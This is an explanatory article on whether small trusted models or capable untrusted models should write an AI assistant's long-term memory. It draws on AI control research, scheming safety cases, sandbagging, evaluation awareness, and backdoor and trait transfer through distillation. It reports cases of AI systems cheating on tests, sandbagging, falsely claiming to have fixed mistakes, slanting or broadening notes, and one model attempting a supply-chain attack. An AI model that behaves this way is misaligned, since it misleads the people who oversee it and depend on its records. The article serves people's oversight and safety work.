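# Trusted weaker models versus capable untrusted models as writers of an AI assistant's memory

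## What a memory writer does, and what "trusted" means

An AI assistant built on a large language model works from its context, the text available to the model while it answers. When a session ends, the model loses that text. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for the company's hosted agents, says that by default every session starts fresh and the agent loses whatever state it had built up. Long-term memory is the usual remedy. A model reviews past sessions and stores notes on them, and the software loads some of those notes into later sessions.

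The memory writer, or summarizer, is the model that turns sessions into notes. The notes kept from one session to the next make up the memory store. The reader is the model that later answers or acts with those notes in its context, and it is usually the assistant itself. The writer can be the same model as the reader or a different one. An operator can choose a small writer that people understand fairly well, or a strong one that will write better notes but may share whatever unwanted tendencies the assistant has.

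### One conversation through write, retrieve and read

The following example is adapted from those in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT. In May, a user asks an assistant to outline a work trip to Singapore in July. She mentions that she is vegetarian, that she couldn't sleep in her last hotel because the air conditioning was too weak, and that the assistant must not book a room above $200 a night without asking her. The other forty or so messages in the conversation are about flight times.

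The write stage comes after she leaves. The software hands the transcript to the memory writer with an instruction to keep whatever may be useful later, and the writer returns this note:

> Vegetarian. Work trip to Singapore, July 2026. Needs strong air conditioning to sleep. Ask before booking any room above $200 a night.

In July she opens a new session and asks for a hotel and somewhere to eat on the first night. The software then retrieves notes by searching the store for those relevant to the request, or by loading all of them if there are few. In the read stage, the reader has the notes in its context alongside the new request, and it suggests a vegetarian restaurant and a well-cooled hotel. The only suitable room costs $240, so the assistant asks her before booking it.

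*Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the computing load that memory systems create, divides their work into seven stages: ingestion, memory construction, storage, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation and maintenance. The writer constructs memories and maintains them by merging, updating and deleting old notes. In many current systems maintenance is weak or missing, so notes accumulate.

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) puts the same picture into two equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and takes an action

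$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the memory store, $R$ is retrieval, $g_t$ stands for the agent's current goals, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model that acts, with weights $\theta$. In the terms used here, $\pi_\theta$ is the reader. The store then changes:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $U$ is the writer. It takes the old store, the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$, and returns a new store. Besides appending, a good writer summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. The weights $\theta$ belong only to the reader, and the equations don't require $U$ to run on the same model.

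In practice, too, one model can write a memory and another can read it. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash each build memories from the conversations in LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long dialogues. Those three models and a fourth, Qwen 3.8 Flash, then answered the questions from these memories. The readers could use memories that another model had written, and most scored higher overall with Luna's. All three writers are among their makers' lighter, cheaper models, so the experiment is evidence that the choice of writer matters even among small models. It does not show how much a large writer would add.

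### Compaction within a session

Compaction replaces older parts of a running session with a summary to save space. If the Singapore conversation had run to four hundred messages, the software might have replaced the first three hundred with a one-page summary so that the user could continue. Compaction resembles memory writing and often uses similar prompts, but its summary serves a task already under way, and the user is still there to correct it. A memory writer writes for future sessions whose tasks nobody knows yet, usually after the user has left.

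Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, separates compaction from memory across sessions. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a token threshold and a prompt for compaction, and a separate group of settings for memory. By default, Codex considers a thread for memory only after it has been idle for six hours, and excludes threads older than thirty days.

The separation is not always clean. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, lists compaction as one of the ways text gets written to memory. This matters when choosing a writer because, if the assistant compacts its own session and the memory writer sees only the compacted version, the writer can save only what the assistant kept.

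### Why the writer matters

Suppose the writer had kept the diet and the air conditioning but dropped the price rule. In July the assistant would book the $240 room. A better reader would not have prevented this, because the note would have been the same whether or not the May conversation included the rule. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in 2024, which mostly wrote notes in response to strong cues such as an explicit request. OpenAI says using it could feel like talking to someone who "still forgot everything that wasn't written down".

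A system that keeps the old transcripts can still go back to them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now run background jobs that do this. But such a job is another round of writing, so it raises the same question about which model does it. A reader that sees only the notes doesn't benefit until the job has run.

An omission is also hard to detect from the assistant's answers. *MEMAUDIT* (2026), a method for scoring memory writers, starts from the premise that a system can fail in three places: the writer stored the wrong thing, retrieval missed a good note, or the reader did not use what it was given. In the example, each failure leads to the same unwanted booking. An operator who checks only final answers can't tell which failure occurred, and may replace the reader when the writer caused the error.

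Slant is subtler than omission. The writer might have stored "Prefers hotels under $200," which is close to what the user said but turns an instruction into a preference. A reader may then reasonably go over $200 to get good air conditioning. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that most memory systems use a fixed extraction policy to decide what to write. They keep what seems salient or compresses well, without checking whether the record includes its authority (who was entitled to say this), scope and origin. Later stages cannot restore a note's authority once it is lost.

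A bad note can also do harm repeatedly, whereas a bad answer in a chat does its harm in that chat. The note enters every session that loads it, and those sessions produce new text for the writer to work from. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". This could happen in Codex through the step that merges notes. According to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the engineering notes in the Codex code repository, that step ranks notes by how often sessions have used them, and then by how recently. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but it means that a wrong note that sessions keep using will outrank a correct one that no session has used.

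How much the writer's judgement matters depends on what triggers the write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* distinguishes direct writes, where an explicit command sets the content, from inferred writes, where the model's reasoning sets it. "Remember that I'm vegetarian" leaves the writer little to decide. The price rule, mentioned once among forty messages about flights, is stored only if the writer judges it worth keeping. ChatGPT has moved towards inferred writes since 2024, and OpenAI presents the newer system's ability to pick up context without explicit requests as an advantage. Any tendency that distorts the writer's judgement can affect inferred writes more than direct ones.

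### Trusted and untrusted models

The distinction between trusted and untrusted models comes from AI control, a branch of safety research on using AI systems safely even if some of them work against their operators. Buck Shlegeris set it out in the post *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*. A model is trusted if its operators are confident that it is not pursuing hidden aims, either because it is too weak to do so or because other evidence rules it out. Without that confidence, the model is untrusted.

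"Trusted" and "untrusted" describe the state of the evidence about a model. In a comment under the post, Shlegeris wrote that a model can be aligned and still untrusted, because it is capable enough that it could be scheming and its operators cannot be sure it isn't. Calling the strongest available model untrusted therefore does not imply that it is scheming. A trusted model that is working against its operators should not occur, and if one does, somebody trusted it by mistake.

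This definition of "trusted" is also narrower than the everyday word. By "unaligned" Shlegeris meant a model that tries to defeat safety measures in order to grab power. A model may flatter its users, cheat on tasks or favour its own output over better work without any such plan. A small trusted model can also have these stable tendencies, or dispositions. An operator who mainly fears that the assistant will describe its own past work too favourably therefore needs evidence about that tendency in whichever model writes the memory, not just evidence that the model is too weak to scheme.

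A trusted writer is not necessarily an accurate one. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the trusted model in its system as one "assumed to try to follow the user, not to be correct". Such a writer can lose the price rule because it fails to see that the rule matters. The paper's results show that a model can behave well without being competent. Models were given 96 ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clear storage. The small model, working alone, made an unauthorized change in 1 run and left the work unfinished in 92, though a run could count as unfinished if the model stopped to ask a question. The strong model made an unauthorized change in 15 runs and left 77 unfinished. None of these were memory tasks, so the figures don't show what a small writer would lose from a transcript, but they are a good reason to measure good behaviour and competence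 separately.

Being trusted also doesn't make a writer resistant to malicious text. If the assistant opened a hotel's website during the May session, and the page contained a hidden sentence telling AI systems to record that this user always books with that chain, a trusted writer might well store the claim. The writer would have no hidden aim, but it would have followed an instruction that it should have treated as part of the page. This is prompt injection, and using a weaker model doesn't protect against it. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the guide to an add-on that builds Codex memories from captures of the user's screen, warns that if the user browses a site with malicious instructions, Codex may follow them. Codex also has a setting, off by default, that keeps any thread involving web search or outside tools out of memory generation. The setting limits what the writer reads, so it helps as much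 with a trusted writer as with an untrusted one.

### Who writes memory in current products

Codex writes its memories in the background in two steps, extraction and consolidation. OpenAI's user guide, *Memories*, lists a model setting for each step. `extract_model` sets the model that takes notes on a single thread, and `consolidation_model` sets the model that merges those notes into a common store. The engineering notes describe both steps. During extraction, the software filters each past session down to the parts relevant to memory and sends them to a model, which returns a detailed raw memory and a compact summary, or nothing if the session held nothing useful. The software then strips out secrets. During consolidation, a single agent works through the changes since the last successful run and updates the shared files. It has no network access and can write only locally.

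OpenAI says it uses two steps because extraction has to scale across many sessions, while consolidation has to run one job at a time to keep the shared files consistent. It gives no reason for its choice of model in either step.

Sources disagree about which models Codex uses when the customer leaves both settings blank. The *Chronicle* guide names the customer's default Codex model, and its example of an override is a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. *Codex Memory Uses Models You Did Not Choose?*, an August 2026 blog post from the software vendor Aident AI, relays a bug report in which Codex requested gpt-5.6-luna for extraction and gpt-5.6-terra for consolidation, although the user had selected another company's model. OpenAI recommends Luna for efficient, high-volume work and Terra for a balance of intelligence and cost, and its flagship is a third model, Sol. If the bug report is right, the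 cheapest of the three reads every session and the mid-priced one does the merging. Judging from the price list, that looks like a decision about cost, but OpenAI has not said so.

In Anthropic's Managed Agents, by contrast, the working agent keeps its own notes, reading and editing files in the memory store with the same tools it uses for any other file. The same model writes and reads the memory, and it writes while working on the task. Any Claude model can do this. The platform saves a version of every change, so a developer can later see which session wrote what.

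Notes made this way are piecemeal, and over many sessions the store gathers duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a remedy, which is still a research preview. A dream is a background job that reads an existing store and 1 to 100 session transcripts, then produces a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The original store is unchanged, and the developer can inspect the new one before adopting or discarding it. The developer also picks the model for the job from a list of Fable, Opus and Sonnet versions, which does not include Haiku, Anthropic's small model.

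Anthropic says the purpose of dreams is to improve the quality of the memory store by making it tidier and more current. It advises customers to start with a small batch of sessions and scale up once they are satisfied with the curation. It mentions cost only to warn that the bill grows with the number and length of the transcripts. It does not explain why Haiku is missing from the list, and it gives no safety reason for including the models that are on it.

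Haiku does write memory elsewhere. Anthropic's *Remember* page describes a plugin for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The plugin has Haiku summarize each session into a daily log, compresses the entries every hour, sorts them into a file for the past seven days and an older archive, and loads the relevant parts when the next session begins. Saving a session typically costs less than a cent, which is probably why the plugin uses Haiku, though the page does not give that reason. Logging what changed yesterday is also easier than reorganizing a memory store from a hundred transcripts, as the other Anthropic product does.

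ChatGPT has the largest audience of these products, but the least public detail about how its memory works. OpenAI does not name the model that synthesizes ChatGPT's memories. It says the 2026 redesign was meant to address problems with staleness, correctness and scale, and reports that it cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of the previous level.

None of these pages gives safety as a reason for choosing one writer over another. The companies do take precautions around memory, such as removing secrets, running the agent without network access, saving versions and warning about injection, but these are controls placed around the writer, whichever model it is. Companies don't normally use product documentation to analyze a writer's dispositions, so the lack of such an analysis here doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have weighed those dispositions and found them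 harmless.

An operator who wants to weigh trust against capability can already build each of the main arrangements from existing parts. A small writer, as in the Haiku plugin, is cheap and easier to trust, but may miss things. A capable writer, whether the working agent itself or an Opus model running a dream, should miss less, but it is harder for operators to rule out that it slants the notes. Operators could also split the work by using Codex's two settings to have a small model extract and a strong one consolidate, or the reverse, though OpenAI divided the job for engineering reasons.

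## Deciding whether a smaller model can be trusted with the job

An operator who prefers a small memory writer because it is easier to trust still has to show that the trust is justified. Under Shlegeris's definition, a model counts as trusted if it is too weak to pursue hidden aims or if other evidence rules them out. An assessor would normally check for weakness first, because if the assessor can show that the model is too weak, its aims don't matter. The assessor would then examine the model's behaviour in tests and its lineage, meaning the base model, teachers and training data that produced it.

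### Too weak to scheme

A model schemes if it pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model could not do serious damage by scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) set out the argument and then looked for flaws in it.

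The argument turns on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including who is watching. Write $H$ for "the model could cause severe harm", $S$ for "the model has the stealth of a top human" and $A$ for "the model has enough situational awareness". DeepMind's reasoning is then

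$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H.$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so it cannot cause severe harm. This argument is logically valid and doesn't depend on the model's goals. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat models, which covered sabotage of code, research and decisions. It relied on tests using proxy tasks to support the second premise, that Gemini lacked at least one of the abilities.

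The stealth requirement is based on the claim that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, and that an AI under similar oversight would therefore need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no case studies or data supporting this, and they offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single change made through a privileged channel, even though nobody was hiding anything.

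A memory writer also has a privileged channel, because its notes enter later sessions, often without anyone reading them first. It could deliberately omit the Singapore traveller's price rule without needing much stealth.

The evidence that Gemini lacked the abilities has a different weakness. For each claim $C$ and body of evidence $E$, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more to be expected if the claim were true than if it were false, that is, how far the ratio

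$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \lnot C)}$$

exceeds 1. They gave verbal grades because any numbers would have been too subjective. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

The support is weak because a failed test has several possible explanations. The model may be unable to do the task, it may need better prompting, more tools or a longer history to draw on, or it may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The safety case does not prove that Gemini did not sandbag. Sandbagging is less of a worry with a very weak model, since to do it usefully a model has to notice the test and work out which result would serve its goals. But noticing a test takes situational awareness, which is one of the abilities the tests were supposed to rule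 out, so the argument partly assumes its own conclusion. An assessor can reduce the problem by explicitly telling the candidate to do the stealthy task, coaching it, and training it on successful examples. If it still fails, inability becomes a much better explanation.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not specified whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its tools, guardrails and long-term memory. A result for the bare model does not necessarily apply to a consolidation job that reads its own earlier notes, because a one-off test does not include that history.

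Such a result also goes out of date. Developers are working to improve models' planning and their sense of how other people think because these abilities make a better product, but they also make a model better at deceiving. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would void it. What counts as "small" changes too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models of early 2025, and a cheap model sold at the end of 2026 may be more capable.

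Barrett and colleagues' review was also limited. Six people spent about four person-months on it, with little contact with DeepMind. They judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. Their objection about sandbagging holds whether or not DeepMind did.

For memory, the largest gap in DeepMind's claim is the kind of harm it covers. DeepMind did not define "severe", so the reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A writer that describes the assistant's failures too kindly does far less harm than that. The operator therefore needs a separate claim, such as "given a transcript and the old store, this model cannot slant a note in a way that our checks would miss". That is harder to establish than DeepMind's claim, because slanting a note takes much less skill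 than causing severe harm.

### How the model behaves in tests

If a model's lack of ability can't settle whether to trust it, the operator has to look at how it behaves. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of propensity that follow up earlier tests of ability. The tests give coding agents chances to undermine the safeguards meant to oversee them. Some use simulated settings, and others use traps built from real alignment research code.

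An operator can't assume that a small model will behave well, or better than a larger one. In December 2026 the AI safety and security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes its tests of other companies' models. One test measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of lighter models. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. The gap doesn't show that small models cheat more, because the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides size.

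Training may be one cause of such differences, according to an earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. The models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and more capable models did not clearly do so more often. The institute concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating, a term it uses without necessarily implying that a model intended to deceive. All five were frontier models, so the study doesn't show how small ones behave.

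These rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, but only 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The next-lowest rate on CheatBench was 39%, and Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75%. One of the benchmark's developers told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. An operator can use public rates like these to drop a bad candidate early, but not to predict how often a writer will produce a dishonest note.

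Memory writing has its own opportunities for cheating. A model told to merge a hundred transcripts could read ten and write something plausible about the rest. If its maker trained it against a grader that rewarded tidy notes, it may have learned to write tidy notes whether or not they were right. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that reward hacking is often learned in training this way, and that agents get so many chances to cheat in a day that even a small rate adds up. If a writer had one chance per session and took it 0.8% of the time, a thousand sessions would leave about eight dishonest notes in the store.

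A model's behavior may also depend on how closely it thinks someone is checking. *Why do models task game* reports that beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability causally affect whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task. A writer that behaves well in a test with an obvious grader might behave worse in a background job whose output nobody reads. Asking the model afterwards whether it behaved well won't settle the question, since the models in the UK AISI study judged their own rule-breaking to be wrong less than half the time.

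Prompt injection can mislead even a trusted writer, so it needs a separate test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks in Gray Swan's tests succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

Capable models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and monitoring them after launch may not make up for this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, concludes that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

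A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore separates evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which behaviour stays the same regardless. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during automated audits and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers of the audit need that estimate to correct for the effect.

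OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. One would expect the reverse, with models behaving better when they think someone is watching. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for ranking them.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. In July 2026, during a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on (a supply-chain attack). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,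 that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is fake. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence, because the operator doesn't know how the model would have behaved otherwise.

OpenAI observes that more capable models get better at spotting artificial test environments, so a smaller model's test results should better predict its ordinary behavior. The operator can make the tests more realistic by using the production prompt and real transcripts, with permission. A memory job often consists of turning a transcript into a note, which is much easier to reproduce faithfully in a test than a week of work inside a company's computers.

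### What a small model may inherit

Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, but an operator can also use a model's lineage to decide what else to check. Makers often train small models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger one. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as families whose smaller models benefited from distillation. Hy-Memory, a model trained to write memories, had its maker's flagship model as its teacher. An operator who picks a small writer to avoid the assistant's dispositions may therefore reintroduce them through distillation.

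A teacher model that flatters people writes flattering answers, and a student model trained on those answers learns to flatter too. A developer can look for such answers and remove them. Subliminal learning is harder to guard against, because the student picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025. They told one copy of a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model.

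A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The owl instruction slightly changes those probabilities even when the model is writing numbers. Later research traced much of the effect to a small set of tokens at which teachers with different traits would choose differently. Training pushes the student to make the teacher's choices. Because both models started from the same weights, the changes that reproduce those choices probably also reproduce some of the preference behind them.

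Paraphrases are much closer to session notes than number sequences are. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. In one condition, the system prompt told the model that it loved a particular animal; the control had no system prompt. The researchers instructed the model to preserve the meaning and output only the paraphrase. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those scoring 0.95 or below, along with any containing words linked to the animal. A third model checked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%.

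They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times per question. Students of the teacher that favoured dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between two and three points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

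When the dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students still favoured dolphins by 18.1 points. The equivalent figure for eagles was 12.8. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change from the original model, so frequent mentions of the animal do not explain the preference. The study covers one model and one harmless kind of trait, only two of its five animals showed a strong effect, and no human checked the paraphrases for fidelity. Even so, a developer who read all the training text carefully would probably have found nothing wrong with it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

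A shared base model seems to matter a great deal for whether a trait passes from one model to another. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original work the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base. Gisler and colleagues cite one report of transfer between different base models, but in that case the text still contained hints of the trait after filtering. A small writer usually has different starting weights from the assistant because it is a different size, which gives partial protection. Mansurov and colleagues still found a modest transfer between models of different sizes, though of knowledge rather than a disposition. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the larger model's answers to unrelated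 requests. The smaller model's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, while a teacher that had not seen the questions produced no gain.

Having the student write its own training text doesn't solve the problem either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers to make them misaligned, then used them as teachers. The students started from the original aligned models and trained only on harmless prompts. Some learned from the teacher's text, some from the teacher's full next-token probabilities for that text, and some through on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answer and the teacher only scores the tokens the student chose. Misalignment passed to the students in every case. On-policy distillation transferred more of it than training on the teacher's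 text did, even though those students never saw any text the teacher had written.

Askin and colleagues also varied the task in the teachers' harmful training, using summarization, advice, tutoring and critique. Misalignment transferred more strongly to prompts with the same task as that training than to prompts on the same subject. For a memory writer, it is therefore worth checking how the teacher behaves when it summarizes, whatever the topic. Training on aligned data, or from an aligned teacher, restored good behaviour broadly, so having had a misaligned teacher does not permanently disqualify a model.

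More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, then trained students on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In a separate experiment, the teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. It answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with men's names. Teacher and student shared a base model in both experiments, and the chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its numbers.

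Whether a student model inherits a backdoor from its teacher depends heavily on how it is trained. Mansurov and colleagues built teachers that refused 99% to 100% of requests containing a trigger. Students trained only on the teachers' text, with no examples of the backdoor, refused about 1% of triggered requests on average, barely more than before training. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary requests refused far more often. A student the same size as its teacher refused 85.5% of triggered requests, and smaller students in the two model families refused 56.5% and 19%. The teacher's probabilities carry much more information about a rare trigger than ordinary text, which contains little information about it.

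Text can carry a backdoor when the trigger is in the training prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored teachers into smaller students, with the trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts. They measured selectivity, the rate at which a model gives the planted refusal to the real trigger minus the rate for similar-looking strings. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, Llama students reached 0.910 with a teacher and 0.886 without one, so they learned nearly all of the backdoor from the poisoned examples. The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. It scored 0.013 without one, 0.398 from the teacher's text and 0.513 when it also had the teacher's probabilities. An assessor who finds the same fault in a small model and its teacher therefore can't conclude that the small model inherited it, because both may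 have learned it from similar data.

All of these experiments changed a student's weights by training it. Reading a writer's notes doesn't change an assistant's weights, so the experiments don't show that the assistant would pick up the writer's traits that way. The next section covers other ways notes may influence a reader. Lineage matters here because a writer from an unrelated family is less likely to share the assistant's particular faults, though it may have others.

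### A qualification checklist

An operator could require the following before letting a model write memory:

1. **Claim.** Write down which harms the model must not cause, and exactly what is under test: the model version, the prompt, its tools, and whether it can read its own earlier notes.
2. **Ability.** Tell the model to slant notes on purpose and coach it to do so. Count how many slanted notes get past the checks planned for production.
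3. **Behaviour.** Run it on real transcripts without any such instruction. Include sessions in which the assistant failed, cut corners or flattered the user, and sessions containing planted instructions in web text.
4. **Awareness of the test.** Look for signs that the model suspects a test, and compare its test notes with a sample from production.
5. **Lineage.** Ask the maker for the base model, the teachers and the method of distillation. If the maker won't say, assume that the writer and the assistant are related. Where possible, run the teacher and an unrelated small model on the same transcripts.
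6. **Expiry.** Repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change.

Suppose a travel company is considering a small model, from the same maker as its assistant, to write the assistant's memory. The company asks the model to hide a slant in 50 notes, coaches it on how to do so, and detects the slant in all 50. This is good evidence that the model can't hide a slant, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The company then gives the model 40 transcripts in which the assistant booked the wrong hotel and falsely told the customer it had fixed the mistake. In 12 of the notes, the model records the problem as solved.

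The candidate model has passed on ability but failed on behaviour. It may have no hidden aim and may simply accept what the assistant says about itself. The company runs an unrelated small model on the same transcripts. If that model makes about as many errors, small models probably struggle to check such claims against the rest of a session. If it makes only one or two, it becomes more likely that the candidate inherited a habit from its maker's larger models, though the unrelated model may just be a better reader. Either way, the company could let the candidate record that a customer is vegetarian, but should not rely on it to record how well the assistant did its job.

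## What a capable writer could carry into memory

The small model in the last example recorded a false claim of success in 12 of 40 notes. A stronger writer would probably catch more of these claims, which mostly takes careful reading. But something led the assistant to make them, perhaps training that rewarded sounding successful. A strong writer from the same maker may have the same tendency, and the assistant writing its own notes certainly would. Either could understand the session and still write a note that favours the assistant.

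### Four ways into a note

Suppose that on the Singapore trip the assistant booked the $240 room without asking, the traveller complained, and the assistant apologised. She mentioned that her employer would "probably" pay up to $250 now. Later, while getting into a taxi, she told the assistant to book a table for dinner without checking with her.

The writer first chooses what to keep:

> Found a hotel in Singapore with strong air conditioning.  
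> Booked a vegetarian restaurant for the first night.

Both lines are true, but they omit the complaint. Anyone who checked the note line by line against the transcript would find nothing wrong with it. A writer might leave the complaint out because it is vain, or because it pays more attention to the start of a conversation than to the rest. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize news interviews and product reviews. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the opening third of the source than to the middle third.

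The writer also chooses how to describe what it keeps:

> The room cost slightly more than the user's usual budget.  
> She had a question about the booking, and the assistant answered it.

Here a broken rule has become a small overrun, and a complaint has become a question. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86% of cases. For the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, as happened to this complaint. The models were small and are now old, so the rates are of historical interest, but these models softened the text without any motive to do so. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) used paraphrases optimised for persuasion to show that wording can sway a reader even when it contains no instruction or evidence.

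A third possibility is that the writer turns a guess into a fact:

> The user's employer pays for hotels up to $250 a night.  
> Updated July 2026.

An unsupported entry is a stored statement that the session does not bear out. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how readers respond when such an entry leaves out a "probably". An agent had to decide on access requests from "Alice", whose true clearance was low. When its context stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models tested granted 81% of the requests. When the context said she was "probably" one, two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. So a writer that drops the "probably" removes information the reader would have used, though these tests were small and constructed.

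Flattery can produce the same error. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks on sixteen models in two agent frameworks. A user made a dubious claim in one chat, and the agent then answered related questions in a new chat with only its own notes. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved a note that gave the claim more authority than the user had. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they already found most convincing. But when the researchers firmly told one model not to save such claims, its failures fell to the level of runs with no saved note, which suggests that the notes caused many of the failures.

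Finally, the writer can record an aim as if it were the user's:

> The user wants bookings made without confirmation.  
> Apply this to all future trips.

She said this about one dinner. The broader rule would suit an assistant whose training rewarded finishing quickly, and it contradicts her instruction about expensive rooms. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that strong models often broaden permissions this way. Their agents did minor coding chores for a user who, when asked to confirm a step, replied something like "you don't need to keep asking me". A judge rated 93% of the 599 resulting notes as broader than the instruction. When the user instead asked the agent to prioritise speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

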